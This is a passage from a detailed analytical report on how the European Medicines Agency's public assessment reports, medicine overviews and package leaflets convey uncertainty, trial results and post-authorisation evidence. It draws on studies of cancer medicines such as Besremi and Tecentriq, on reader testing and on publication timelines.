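| Cause | What it was about the data or the trial that led to the doubt | Nothing |
| Aspect | Which effect is in doubt, and for whom | Safety, in patients aged 75 or over |
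| Type | Whether the information is insufficient, unreliable, conflicting or hard to interpret | Probably insufficient, though "poorly characterised" is vague |
| Strategy | How the regulator dealt with the doubt | Nothing |

Other parts of the EPAR may fill these gaps, but a doctor with an 80-year-old patient would have to search them to find out how many people of that age took the medicine and whether any were harmed. A fuller version could take only two sentences. With an invented number and invented measures, it might read: "Only 12 patients aged 75 or over took lenvatinib in the main trial, too few to estimate how often it causes serious side effects at that age. The product information warns doctors of this, and the company will report separately on older patients in its next study."

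Some assessors already write this way. The EPAR for Zydelig, a blood cancer medicine, explains that the company stopped the main trial early because the medicine was working. There were therefore no data on long-term efficacy, the size of the effect was not well defined, and further follow-up was needed. The explanation covers all four elements in three short sentences, although "further follow-up" is vague about who will do what, and by when.

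Zafiropoulos and colleagues applied the structure to all 263 uncertainties and traced 65% mainly to choices in how the company had developed the medicine, such as a small trial or an unsuitable comparator. In theory, companies could have avoided these uncertainties. The most common type, at 75%, was too little information. Unreliable information made up 28% of the uncertainties for orphan medicines and 13% for the others. Counting the uncertainties would not have shown this difference, because the two groups had similar numbers of them.

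Their figures on strategy seem less reliable. They classified the main response to 67% of the uncertainties as an attempt to reduce the uncertainty. That category includes assumptions, for example that a medicine probably prolongs life because it shrinks many tumours. The researchers debated whether assumptions belonged there. Assumptions seem a poor fit, because someone who makes one has decided to go ahead without learning anything new.

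The structure also doesn't show how serious a doubt is. Zafiropoulos and colleagues suggest that readers can partly infer this from the strategy, since a demand for a new trial implies a bigger problem than a line in the product information. But a regulator may also settle for a warning because a trial is impossible. The model needs more testing as well. Only two experienced assessors, both co-authors of the paper, gave feedback on it, and nobody measured whether different people would classify the same sentence the same way.

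In *Regulatory science*, an editorial whose first author works at EMA, Barbier, Torre and Janssens (2026) write that there is still no generally agreed way to define, categorise and communicate uncertainties. They suggest that the assessment template could require a cause, aspect, type and strategy for each uncertainty. They also note that EMA's list of research needs includes better ways to communicate uncertainty in EPARs, particularly for HTA bodies.

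### How assessors come to doubt a claim

A better template would still depend on assessors noticing the uncertainties. According to Barbier, Torre and Janssens, an ethnographic study at the Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board shows that assessors search for uncertainties, and that finding them takes effort and depends on the context.

The researcher spent 11 months observing meetings, followed two medicines closely and took detailed notes on about 40. Assessors treated the company's file as an argument for approval and looked for what the company might be hiding. When an effect was large, they doubted that flaws in the trial could explain all of it, so they worried less about a protocol violation that might have discredited a weaker result. They were also quicker to question results that clashed with what they expected from similar medicines, official guidelines or their own work with patients.

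Even an untidy file could make assessors suspicious. In one case, two assessors noticed that the company had included charts of how the medicine worked in some groups of patients but had left out the chart for one important effect. They found this odd and wanted to ask about it, but a colleague thought the overall effect was so clear that the answer would add little. Assessors also disagreed about whether a problem was a major objection or a lesser concern.

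These are reasonable ways for experienced people to work, but they mean that the uncertainty section depends partly on who did the assessment. A different team might have raised other doubts about the same file or given the same doubts more weight. Readers of the merged text in an EPAR rarely see such differences.

The study is limited as evidence about EPARs because the researcher observed internal discussions at one agency and did not compare them with the published reports. The material also comes mostly from difficult cases, because the meetings spent little time on easy ones. One interviewee estimated that about one case in four takes a lot of work.

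### Whether readers can follow the reasons

To explain a decision, a report has to list the doubts and show why the benefits outweighed them. In their 2014 comparison of regulators, Leong and colleagues also examined three regulators' summaries of Zaltrap, a medicine for advanced bowel cancer. They checked the summaries against the 19 applicable items in a short version of their template. The Australian regulator's conclusion covered 16 of these, the US regulator's summary 10 and the EPAR's summary 9.

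None of the three explained why the assessors included some benefits and harms in the final judgement and left out others. This omission matters more than the scores because, if six side effects appear in the argument for a medicine and a seventh doesn't, readers can't tell whether the assessors thought the seventh was trivial, doubted that the medicine caused it or overlooked it.

The scores are a weak guide to quality. They cover only one medicine, and only the summaries were scored, so the EPAR lost points for omitting conclusions on manufacturing that belong in the full report. The template came from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, where one of the three authors worked, so a low score partly means that a regulator organises its reports differently from the template.

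EMA did better in a later comparison that used a successor to that template. *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* (Keyter, Salek and colleagues, 2020) looked at reports on three newer medicines from the same four regulators. Only the EPARs had an effects table, and only they had a section on the importance of the benefits and harms. This is progress, though the comparison mainly checks whether a report has a place for each kind of information. In the Leqembi report, the section on importance still left gaps in the committee's reasoning.

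Few researchers have asked readers what they think of EPARs. For *Regulatory Information and Guidance on Biosimilars and Their Use Across Europe* (2022), Barbier, Mbuaki and colleagues interviewed 14 health professionals and people from the pharmaceutical industry in early 2019. The interviewees valued the EPAR as a record of how EMA had reached its decision, and those from industry used it to learn about competing products. But they said it required an ability to "read between the lines". They wanted assessors to justify their decisions in more depth, for example by explaining why they had found something acceptable.

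That complaint applies to the unexplained equivalence margins that Mielke and colleagues often found in biosimilar reports. A statistician may be able to guess the reasoning from the guidelines and earlier cases, but most doctors can't, and even a statistician would be better off knowing the actual reason.

The interviewees also considered the EPAR too long and complex to help doctors in their daily work. Most thought that individual doctors were unlikely to read it, and some said that doctors generally did not know it existed. Several wanted a shorter version that would explain why EMA had accepted the product as a biosimilar. One health professional praised newer reports for a concluding section on this question, because readers can go straight to it. A brief explanation of EMA's reasons may therefore be more useful to these readers than more pages of results.

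Fourteen interviewees are too few to represent Europe's doctors, and the researchers found them through professional organisations and their own network. The interviews were mainly about guidance on biosimilars, and EPARs were one of several topics. The interviewees probably also knew more about EPARs than most doctors do, so if they had to infer what the reports left unsaid, less experienced readers are likely to struggle more.

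### Doubts at EMA and refusals to pay

HTA bodies must advise on payment for the medicines EMA assesses, so they have a practical reason to care about its doubts. In *Associations between uncertainties identified by the European Medicines Agency*, Bloem, Vreman and colleagues (2021) tested whether medicines that EMA was less sure about received less favourable recommendations from these bodies. They collected 121 recommendations from France, the Netherlands, Scotland, and England and Wales on 36 new medicines approved in 2009 and 2010.

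Each medicine could receive up to three marks for uncertainty. It received one if EMA had raised major objections to the methods of the main trials. It received another if the main result was still statistically uncertain at approval or if there were serious safety concerns. It received the last if it had no large effect, met no important medical need and offered no compelling clinical benefit. No marks counted as low uncertainty, one as medium, and two or three as high.

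| EMA's uncertainty | Recommendations | HTA body found the medicine less effective than the alternative, or lacked the data to tell | HTA body advised against paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 25% | 25% |
| Medium | 63 | 43% | 25% |
| High | 30 | 47% | 40% |

A negative finding on effectiveness was 1.9 times as likely when uncertainty was high as when it was low (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.9), and advice against payment was 1.6 times as likely (0.7 to 3.5). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the results. Among medicines that all four bodies had assessed, the ratios were higher, at 2.1 and 2.4, but those intervals also included 1. The intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the 121 recommendations as independent, although up to four bodies were often judging the same medicine on much the same trials.

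If the link is real, HTA bodies may be reading EMA's doubts and acting on them. Bloem and colleagues found many references to EPARs in the HTA reports, and some bodies require companies to submit the EPAR. But HTA bodies also examine the trials themselves, so a weak trial could worry both sets of experts even if neither read the other's work. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether clearer wording in an EPAR would change anyone's advice, because the researchers measured uncertainty partly from confidential EMA reports.

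Regulators and HTA bodies often have doubts about different things. *Decision making under uncertainty* (Vreman, Naci and colleagues, 2020) compared their reviews of the same kind of evidence in Europe and the United States. Regulators reported doubts about safety for 85–94% of medicines, and HTA bodies for 53–59%. Regulators reported doubts about how a medicine compares with relevant alternatives for 12–32% of medicines, and HTA bodies for 88–100%.

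Similarly, in the cancer study, doubts about efficacy compared with existing treatments were not among the four most common kinds of doubt about efficacy, so they accounted for at most 20 of the 800 uncertainties. An EPAR could therefore explain all of EMA's own doubts and still contain little of what an HTA body most wants to know. Assessors could at least state plainly when the trials do not compare a medicine with existing treatments. The EPAR for the breast cancer medicine Talzenna does this in one sentence, which states that nobody had compared the medicine directly with platinum chemotherapy.

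## How well the public summaries reflect the full reports

EMA meets its legal duty to inform patients with the medicine overview, usually a page or two long, at the top of the medicine's web page. Few patients will search a long technical report for one sentence about a missing comparison. The overview's writers have the full report, so if the overview omits a serious doubt that the assessors recorded, EMA had the information and did not pass it on.

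### How EMA makes an overview

Medical writers at EMA start drafting the summary as soon as the CHMP has given its opinion, according to the slides *How are medicines evaluated at the EMA Part II Pharmacovigilance*. They use the adopted assessment report, the product information, a house style guide and a glossary of medical terms, according to *EPAR summaries* (2014), EMA's explanation for patient organisations. The draft then goes to the EMA staff responsible for the product, the Rapporteur and Co-Rapporteur, patients with relevant experience, and the company. Patients have ten days to comment. EMA finalises the text within about a month, the CHMP adopts it, and translators put it into every official EU language.

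The company comments on the draft overview, although EMA keeps control of the wording. This role is easy to miss, since *Medicine overview* (Scanlan, 2017), a presentation by an EMA official, lists the reviewers as experts, committee members and patients. EUPATI's *Patients’ involvement in product information* reports that EMA takes up close to half of patients' comments on overviews, leaflets and safety notices. There seems to be no equivalent figure for companies' comments, so outsiders can't tell how much influence companies have.

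Every overview answers the same questions, in the same order. In the 2014 version there were seven:

- what the medicine is and which disease it treats
- how patients take it
- how it works in the body
- which benefits the studies showed
- what its risks are
- why the EU approved it
- what EMA and others are doing to keep its use safe and effective

None of the question headings in the public summary is about what remains unknown, though a writer can mention doubts under the benefits or the reasons for approval. The template for the full report, by contrast, has separate sections for uncertainties.

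The company drafts the doctors' information, which includes a section on the trials, and the package leaflet, which has to agree with it. EU law allows but does not require the leaflet to describe the medicine's benefits, and any such text must be useful to patients and not promote the product. The overview is therefore the only lay document in which patients can expect to read what happened in the trials. But patients have to know about the overview and look for it online, while the leaflet comes in every box.

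Companies must also test their leaflets on readers before the regulator approves them. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) reports that EMA did not test its summaries on members of the public. A patient reviewing a draft can point out a confusing word, but that is a much weaker check than asking ten strangers to find a fact and explain it.

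### What reached the public about 29 cancer medicines

The most thorough comparison of these documents is *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, which Davis and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2023. They studied all 29 new cancer medicines that the EU authorised from 2017 to 2019, which had 32 approved uses, or indications, between them. For each medicine, they compared the overview, the package leaflet and the doctors' information with the scientific discussion in the full report, a total of 116 documents.

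The researchers first reviewed studies of what patients ask about treatment. Patients want to know what a medicine is for, how it was studied, whether it will help them live longer or feel better, and how sure anyone can be. The researchers turned these questions into a coding scheme and recorded what each document contained. At least two people worked on every type of document, and the team discussed disagreements until they agreed.

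The full reports contained much that a patient might want to know. For 23 of the 32 indications, there was no evidence at approval that the medicine extended life or improved quality of life. The EU had approved these on surrogate endpoints, such as tumour shrinkage or the time before the cancer grew. EMA's assessors had questioned the evidence of benefit for 31 indications, and had raised at least three types of concern for 21 of them. For eight indications, they could not reach a consensus that the benefits outweighed the risks.

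The three shorter documents passed on very different amounts of this.

| Information given, out of 32 indications | Doctors' information | Medicine overview | Package leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of the main studies' design | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Complete results for the primary endpoints | 31 | 24 | 0 |
| Whether the medicine extended life | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Whether it improved quality of life | 8 | 0 | 0 |

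Davis and colleagues also judged whether each overview described the benefits accurately, meaning that the description was consistent with the full report and unlikely to mislead. Twenty-five overviews passed and seven failed. The table's figure of 24 is different because it counts overviews with complete information on the benefits measured by the primary endpoints. An overview could be incomplete without being misleading, or give all the main results and then add a misleading remark.

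These are fairly good scores for a short lay document. Most overviews described the trials correctly and gave the main result. They did far worse at explaining what the result meant for patients. Only four stated whether the medicine had been shown to extend life, and in all four cases it had. Of the other 28, three left out a survival benefit that the trials had shown, and 25 did not mention that there was no evidence of one.

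A reader who knew this could take the omission of survival from a summary as a bad sign, and would have been right in 25 of 28 cases. But patients have no reason to know it. If a summary says that a cancer medicine worked in trials and doesn't mention survival, many people will assume that the medicine helps patients live longer.

For 14 indications, at least one main study had no comparison group, so every patient in it received the new medicine. Six of the 14 overviews made this clear. Tumours seldom shrink without treatment, so a trial like this can show that a medicine acts on the cancer. But it can't reliably show whether patients live longer than they would have on another treatment, because patients in the trial may have been healthier to begin with than those given other treatments.

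The assessors' doubts rarely appeared in any of the three documents, even for the eight indications on which the assessors were split. Concerns about whether the results applied to patients outside the trial were a partial exception. The information for doctors gave the trial results in detail but usually left out the assessors' doubts, so a patient can't count on a doctor to pass them on.

None of the 32 leaflets gave trial results, but 30 explained how the medicine works in the body. They typically said that it destroys cancer cells or helps the immune system attack them. Davis and colleagues quote six such leaflets for medicines with no proven effect on survival or quality of life, all for late-stage cancers. Readers can easily take a description of a laboratory mechanism as a promise that the treatment will work.

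The study covers only three years of approvals and only cancer medicines, which often reach the market with less complete evidence than other medicines. The researchers defined accuracy strictly, counting an omission as an inaccuracy if it might lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the benefit. But they were lenient in relying on the doubts that EMA's assessors had written down, because an earlier study that used a standard tool for judging bias had found more problems with missing data than the assessors usually raised.

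The problem also exists in the United States. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the official US labels of new cancer medicines reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's reviewers had considered important. The FDA's lay summaries of trials have similar gaps. The summary for tarlatamab, a lung cancer medicine, omits the fact that the main trial had no control group.

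### Besremi's failed endpoint

Besremi (ropeginterferon alfa-2b) treats polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer in which the body makes too many red blood cells, which can thicken the blood. Its main trial was designed to show that Besremi was not much worse than hydroxycarbamide (hydroxyurea), an established treatment.

Researchers have to define "not much worse" in advance by setting a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. In this case it was 10 percentage points. The trial then has to show, after allowing for chance, that any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

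The primary endpoint combined three laboratory criteria with a normal spleen size after 12 months, according to HAS, the French HTA body. *Ropeginterferon alfa-2b versus standard therapy for polycythaemia vera (PROUD-PV and CONTINUATION-PV)*, a notice from the British pharmacy service SPS, reports that 21% of patients on Besremi met it, compared with 28% on hydroxycarbamide. The 7-point gap is smaller than 10 points, but the trial could not rule out a gap larger than 10, so it did not show non-inferiority.

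The case for Besremi then rested on a different endpoint and a looser standard, both adopted after the trial. Besremi met one of the secondary endpoints, but only with a margin of 20 percentage points instead of 10. If 60 out of 100 patients respond to the older treatment, a 10-point margin means the trial has to rule out a response in fewer than 50 out of 100 on the new one, while a 20-point margin lowers that threshold to 40. The main reason to set the margin beforehand is that anyone who has seen the data can choose one the medicine will meet.

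The full report describes all of this, but according to Davis and colleagues, the overview and the doctors' information leave out both the failed result and the wider margin. Of the 32 indications, Besremi's was the only one for which they judged the doctors' information inaccurate.

The approval may still have been reasonable. The EU approved Besremi for adults without symptoms of an enlarged spleen, according to EMA's *Besremi* page, so spleen size may have been a poor measure for these patients. In an extension of the trial, 50 of 95 patients on Besremi (53%) had a good blood response and a lower burden of disease after three years, compared with 28 of 74 (38%) on hydroxycarbamide. HAS drew no conclusion from the extension about the size of the effect, because the company had not defined a statistical hypothesis for it in advance. A patient choosing between the two treatments could reasonably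 accept the argument for Besremi, but would first need to know that the planned comparison had failed. One sentence would be enough to tell them: "By the measure chosen in advance, the main study did not show that Besremi works as well as the standard treatment."

### Tecentriq and other favourable wording

Tecentriq (atezolizumab) is an immunotherapy that the EU approved for advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. A trial of 931 patients who had already had chemotherapy was designed to show that Tecentriq extended life compared with more chemotherapy, but failed to. The overview reports that patients on Tecentriq "lived slightly longer", 8.6 months compared with 8, and adds that the difference could be due to chance.

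In a talk at EMA, *The good, the bad, and the uncertain*, Davis (2023) objected that readers are not told that the trial was large enough to detect a real gain and did not find one. The overview's wording is gentler than the result warrants, but it isn't false, because "could be due to chance" fairly describes a result that was not statistically significant, and the overview gives both survival figures. The researchers must still have counted it among the 28 that did not state whether the medicine extended life, so their figure of four looks a little harsh.

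More seriously, the written information for patients and doctors included none of the assessors' doubts about the efficacy of Tecentriq. Patients read in the leaflet that it helps the immune system to fight the cancer. The assessors had written of "substantial uncertainties regarding the efficacy" of the drug and could not agree on whether to approve it for this cancer. For patients who had not yet had chemotherapy, the evidence was a single trial with no comparison group, in which fewer patients responded than in an earlier group on other treatment.

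Davis and colleagues give four more examples of overviews that could mislead.

| Medicine and disease | In the full report | In the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Rubraca, ovarian cancer | Tumours responded in 54% of the main group of patients | Only a rate of 65%, from a subgroup defined afterwards |
| Kymriah, lymphoma | The main study had no comparison group | Results "comparable" to those in studies of standard treatments |
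| Kymriah, leukaemia | The main study had no comparison group | A better result than those seen with other named medicines |
| Vitrakvi, tumours with a particular gene change | No benefit on any measure of quality of life | A suggestion that rapid shrinkage of tumours relieves symptoms |

The Kymriah comparisons may have been the best available, and they could help a patient if the overview explained how weak they were. Patients in separate studies can differ in age, health and earlier treatment, so a better result in one study doesn't show that the medicine tested there is better.

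In all six of these cases, including Besremi and Tecentriq, the overview makes the medicine look better than the full report does. Three overviews also left out a proven survival benefit, which neither EMA nor a company would want to hide, so the differences probably don't all come from EMA defending its decisions or companies improving the text when they review it. Poor prompts in the template explain omissions in both directions, while the favourable wording may have more to do with the need to explain why the EU approved a medicine. The causes remain uncertain because the researchers compared finished texts and did not see the drafts or the reviewers' comments.

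### What readers understand

A correct sentence can still mislead readers who do not know its technical meaning. In the overview for the kidney cancer medicine Fotivda, EMA wrote that patients "lived for longer without their disease worsening". This refers to progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, which a medicine can lengthen without helping patients live longer.

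Davis described two American studies of how people read such phrases. In research by the FDA, patients and members of the public thought that common descriptions of progression-free survival and tumour response meant that people lived longer. In a randomised trial with nearly 900 adults, people were more likely to make this mistake if the text did not state outright that nobody knew whether the medicine extended life. Neither study used EMA's overviews, but the phrases were very similar.

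Raynor and Bryant tested EMA's summary for Bondronat, a medicine used to prevent fractures when breast cancer has spread to the bones and to lower high calcium levels in the blood. They picked 19 key points and interviewed 40 members of the public in the Leeds area, ten for each of four versions of the text. Readers had to find each point and explain it in their own words. A point passed if 90% of readers could find it and 90% of those could explain it, the same target as for package leaflets.

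Only six of the 19 points passed, both on paper and on screen. The researchers then rewrote the summary with clearer headings, shorter sentences, bullet points and everyday words. In the new version, 14 points passed on paper and 16 on screen. The table gives the number of readers, out of ten, who found and understood some of the points.

| Point | Paper, original | Paper, revised | Screen, original | Screen, revised |
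|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the report | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Who made the decision | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| What the tablets can do to the food pipe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What the committee decided | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| That it weighed benefits against risks | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Which group of patients had new bone problems first | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Nearly all readers of the original learned that the committee had approved the medicine, but far fewer understood the rest. The last row matters most for the trial evidence because it shows whether readers knew which group of patients had done better. Only half of the on-screen readers knew this, and the rewrite made no difference. Clearer headings evidently help people find a result more than interpret it.

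With ten readers per version, one person's answer could decide whether a point passed. The study also tested only one summary and excluded people with the disease, who might have tried harder or known more. Raynor and Bryant both had roles in the company that ran the interviews, which sells this kind of testing. Still, one or two unusual participants could not explain improvements from no readers to nine or ten. An earlier Danish study by Askehave and Zethsen asked lay people for their opinions and had them mark difficult passages. Most of them also did not think the summaries were understandable and useful.

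EMA acted on some of this. *EPAR summary template*, Glanville's slides on the revision EMA planned for late 2012, cited user tests in support of several changes. Writers would say what the medicine is used for at the start, where readers expected it, and describe each study together with its result. The old template put study designs and results in separate sections, which people found harder to follow.

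EMA revised the template again in 2017, after patients told it that the name "EPAR summary" meant nothing to outsiders and that the text contained too much about committees and procedures. According to Scanlan, the document became an overview of the medicine "and why it is authorised in the EU", and EMA removed references to committees and regulatory processes. These changes probably made it easier to read, but writers can't easily tell readers that committee members disagreed if they may not mention the committee.

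Raynor and Bryant's scores therefore describe a format that EMA has since changed twice. More recent evidence comes from the agency's own survey, which Ester presented in *Medicine overviews*. The respondents were 276 patients and members of the public and 135 health professionals. Only 44% of the patients and 67% of the professionals knew that EMA published plain-language summaries. Those who used them were generally satisfied with the content and language, and 93% of the professionals thought that an overview would help patients understand their treatment.

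Awareness among the general public is probably lower than these figures, since people who answer an EMA survey are more likely to know the agency's work. The survey also collected opinions without testing understanding, so a reader may be satisfied with an overview that left them wrongly believing a medicine extends life.

People also disagree about what an overview should contain. The patients in EMA's survey named side effects, how the medicine works and its benefits as the most helpful parts. Davis (2025), in *Are patients and the public getting the information they need to make informed treatment decisions?*, reported a poll of about 30 patients, consumers, clinicians and other experts. In that poll, 92% thought it essential to explain what difference the medicine had made to patients in studies, 79% to explain what is not known about its benefits, and only 12% to explain how it works.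 The poll was small, and experts may value evidence more than most patients do. But EMA's respondents were unlikely to name information about what is unknown as the most helpful part, because the overviews seldom include it.

### What patients reported in the trials

Patient-reported outcomes are trial results that come directly from patients, who rate their own pain, tiredness, ability to do daily tasks or quality of life. In *From clinical trials to informing clinical decision-making*, Sauchelli, Levy and colleagues (2025) checked how often these results get from the full report into the doctors' information or the package leaflet. They covered 140 non-cancer uses that EMA recommended for new medicines from 2018 to 2022.

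The full reports contained patient-reported results from the main studies for 98 of the 140 uses. For 63 of those 98, the doctors' information or the leaflet included a statement about these results. The leaflet for one other medicine, Myalepta, included a statement about hunger and energy levels, but the researchers found no patient-reported data behind it in the full report.

The type of result made a large difference.

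| Patient-reported result in the full report | Uses with such data | Uses with a statement in the doctors' information or leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 98 | 63 (64%) |
| Primary endpoint | 24 | 24 (100%) |
| Symptoms | 71 | 56 (79%) |
| Daily functioning | 35 | 19 (54%) |
| Quality of life | 61 | 23 (38%) |

Quality of life was the result the public summaries were most likely to leave out, though patients care about it a great deal. Some of these omissions are justified. A company may measure quality of life as one of many minor endpoints, without a proper statistical test. Patients who know they are taking a new medicine may also rate their quality of life more highly. Only one of the nine uses supported by trials without a comparison group had a statement about quality of life, which suggests that EMA applied a sensible standard of evidence.

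Leaving out disappointing results is harder to justify. If a trial measured tiredness properly and the medicine did nothing for it, patients would benefit from knowing. Of the 64 uses with a statement, 60 had one describing a benefit and only two had one reporting no effect. The study did not count how many trials had found no effect, so it can't show that companies or regulators left out such results.

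The counts do not cover the medicine overview, so they can't show whether EMA's writers do better than the companies. AbbVie, a drug company, funded the research and employed two of the authors. Companies use statements about patients' experience to show the value of their products, so they benefit when official documents include more such statements. That interest may explain why Sauchelli and colleagues say more about how to get favourable results included than about unfavourable ones, though it does not make the counts wrong.

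### Whether a short summary has room for doubt

A short overview has to leave out most of the full report, and newly diagnosed patients can't be expected to follow arguments about missing data. Raynor and Bryant's readers had trouble finding facts in a two-page document, and more text could have made this worse. A full list of the assessors' doubts might also frighten people away from a treatment that would help them. Davis and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how much information is best.

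But lack of space does not explain the most important omissions. EMA could state that a study had no comparison group, or that nobody knows whether a medicine extends life, in about a dozen words. Most overviews use more than that to explain how the medicine works. The writers could also save space by including only the doubts that could affect a patient's decision. They should mention a failed primary endpoint, for example, but can leave an open question about a rare drug interaction to the full report.

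Two American doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, developed a format for this called the drug facts box. It is a short table that shows a medicine's benefits and harms side by side, in numbers, followed by a plain statement of what is uncertain. According to Davis, large randomised trials found that it improved people's understanding and decisions. These trials took place in the United States, so EMA would need to test a European version in several languages. Woloshin also works with Davis on this research, so readers should allow for his interest in the format.

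EMA does not appear to have published a written reply to the 2023 study. EMA (2023) lists the study on the agenda for a September 2023 meeting of its working parties for patients and health professionals, just before a revision of the template for package leaflets. EMA's head of oncology, Francesco Pignatti, had replied to a 2017 study by Davis and colleagues on cancer medicines approved without clear evidence of longer or better life. Pharmafile's *EMA responds to criticism of its cancer drug approvals* reports that he wrote that the findings were "not surprising to anyone familiar with cancer drug development". That may be a fair defence of the approvals, but patients are not familiar with cancer drug development and need to be told when such evidence is missing.

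Since then EMA has concentrated on the leaflet. A working group set up in June 2023 is considering a key information section at the start of the leaflet, which could include benefits. According to Davis, EMA asked the public in April 2025 whether it wanted such a section but did not propose content or a format. She and her colleagues have designed a randomised trial with 2,000 British adults to test how such a section changes what people expect of a new medicine. The results could also help the writers of overviews, who face the same wording problem.

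A leaflet is harder to change than an overview. As Davis and colleagues point out, the law allows companies to describe benefits and doubts in a leaflet but doesn't require it, so regulators can't force them to. EMA writes the overview itself, from a template that it can amend without new legislation, as it did in 2012 and 2017. It could add an eighth question about what is still unknown and require the overview of every cancer medicine to address survival. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues were still criticising the overviews for describing surrogate endpoints misleadingly and for not mentioning when evidence on survival or quality of life is missing. They cite the 2023 study and did not check newer overviews, so some may have improved.

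## How soon the reports appear and whether they are kept up to date

Readers of EPARs can face three delays. After the CHMP gives its opinion, they wait for EMA to publish the report. Later, they wait for new evidence to reach the medicine's web page. If they want the unpublished documents behind a report, they have to ask EMA for them, and that wait can be by far the longest.

### From opinion to publication

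EMA has turned the law's undefined "immediately" into a timetable of its own, which EMA (2025) sets out.

| Outcome | Short public notice | Assessment report |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine authorised | Friday after the committee's meeting | About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision |
| New medicine refused | Friday after the meeting | About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision |
| Application withdrawn | Friday after the next meeting | Within 3 months of the withdrawal letter, if the committee had adopted a report |
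| New use of an existing medicine authorised | Friday after the meeting | About 2 weeks after the Commission's decision |
| New use refused | Friday after the meeting | 4 to 5 weeks after the committee's opinion |

EMA waits for the Commission's decision mainly because its duty to publish begins only when the Commission grants an authorisation. The outcome can also change before then, since the company may ask for a re-examination or withdraw its application, and the Commission may send a question back to the committee, as it did with Leqembi.

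These are good reasons to hold back the instructions for using a medicine that nobody can yet sell, but weaker reasons to hold back the assessment report, which the committee has already adopted. EMA publishes reports on withdrawn applications and refused new uses without waiting for a Commission decision, so it could probably publish other reports earlier, with a clear label. But the wait does little harm to patients, who normally can't get a new medicine before the decision.

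The Commission has up to 67 days to decide, and the shortest time in EFPIA's *A once in a generation opportunity to optimise regulatory timelines* is 33 days. With EMA's two weeks added, a report should usually appear between seven and twelve weeks after the opinion. But the Commission took five months to decide on Leqembi. During that time, EMA's timetable provided for short public notices but not the full report, which contained the dissenting members' reasons.

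Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often EMA keeps to its two-week timeframe for EPARs. The evidence of lateness is old and comes from Prescrire's requests for overdue EPARs between 2005 and 2008. The nearest recent figure is for the companies' trial reports. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* (Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2021) found that trial reports for cancer medicines became available a median of 1.21 years after EMA's procedure had ended. EMA now aims to publish trial reports about two months after the Commission's decision.

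Trial reports are far longer than EPARs and must be anonymised before publication, so their delay is a poor guide to how long EPARs take. The delay is still a reason to check EMA's timetable against records, which a researcher could do by comparing the date of each Commission decision with the date EMA first posted the EPAR.

### How the page changes after authorisation

When new evidence arrives, EMA adds documents to the medicine's page and updates some of those already there, but it doesn't rewrite the original assessment report. If the EU approves a new use, EMA publishes a separate assessment report on it, with any divergent opinions, and updates the product information and, where necessary, the medicine overview. It also keeps a running list of changes, called "Procedural steps taken and scientific information after authorisation". Someone who wants the full history of an older medicine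 may have to read the original report, several later ones and the list.

EMA publishes less about most other changes. It updates the product information about two weeks after the Commission's decision, or four to five weeks after the committee's opinion if the Commission does not need to decide at once. But it publishes an assessment report only if it considers the change particularly important, such as a switch from a conditional to a full authorisation. Companies also regularly review a medicine's side effects worldwide, and EMA publishes its assessment of these reviews only when the resulting changes have "significant clinical relevance". Readers may therefore see a new warning without the evidence behind it.

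Prescrire International's *European Medicines Agency* (2022) gives two examples of documents that EMA did not publish. EMA extended the use of the antidepressant duloxetine to children with an anxiety disorder by changing the dosing section of the information for doctors. The committee's 38-page report on the change was available only on request. In 2017, after a death linked to selexipag, a medicine for high blood pressure in the lungs, EMA's drug safety committee published a few lines but not its 79-page document, which contained details of the deaths, the company's answers and the committee's own analysis.

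EMA's timetable also starts only when a procedure ends, so it doesn't limit the time between the first sign of a problem and the update. In March 2011 EMA began a nine-month review of whether the diabetes medicine pioglitazone raised the risk of bladder cancer. In May EMA refused to give its data on the risk to the journal Prescrire, because disclosure could influence the review's conclusions. The French regulator sent Prescrire three reports of bladder cancer during the same period.

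EMA's argument has some merit, since half-finished analyses can mislead people, and companies may use them to lobby the committee. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, accepted a similar argument in 2013 about another medicine. But case reports are evidence rather than a record of the committee's deliberations, and doctors were still prescribing pioglitazone while EMA considered the reports.

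EMA has since begun to publish more without waiting for requests. According to the *Follow-up reply of the European Medicines Agency* (2024), in October 2023 it extended publication of risk management plans, including later updates, to all centrally authorised medicines. Readers can see in these plans which safety studies a company still has to do.

### Tracing the results of safety studies

It is harder to find out what regulators did with the results. In 2025, a group of researchers published an attempt to do this using only public sources. Some of them worked for companies that run trials and other studies for the drug industry. The group chose 84 safety studies from the EU's register of post-authorisation studies, all of which had finished between July 2012 and December 2020. Half used several healthcare databases.

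The researchers used each study's title, acronym and reference numbers from the register to search the minutes of EMA's drug safety committee, the list of procedural steps in the EPAR, and EMA's pages on nationally authorised medicines. They counted any statement of what followed the study, such as a new warning or a conclusion that the balance of benefits and risks was unchanged.

| What the researchers could find | Studies, out of 84 |
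|---|---|
| A mention of the study in at least one source | 65 (77%) |
| Any regulatory outcome | 39 (46%) |
| An outcome that clearly resulted from that study | 23 (27%) |

Many of the outcomes found were uninformative. For 26 of the 39 studies, the sources included an entry such as "update of RMP" (risk management plan), with no description of what had changed. The procedural steps documents mentioned 45 of the 54 studies on centrally authorised medicines but summarised the regulators' comments for only 17.

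Part of the problem is record-keeping. Every study in the register has a number, but that number appears in the regulatory documents for only five of the 84 studies. The researchers had to match the rest by title, acronym or protocol number, which the documents gave inconsistently. They recommend a single identifier for each study, used from the regulator's first request to the final outcome. This would cost little compared with the studies themselves.

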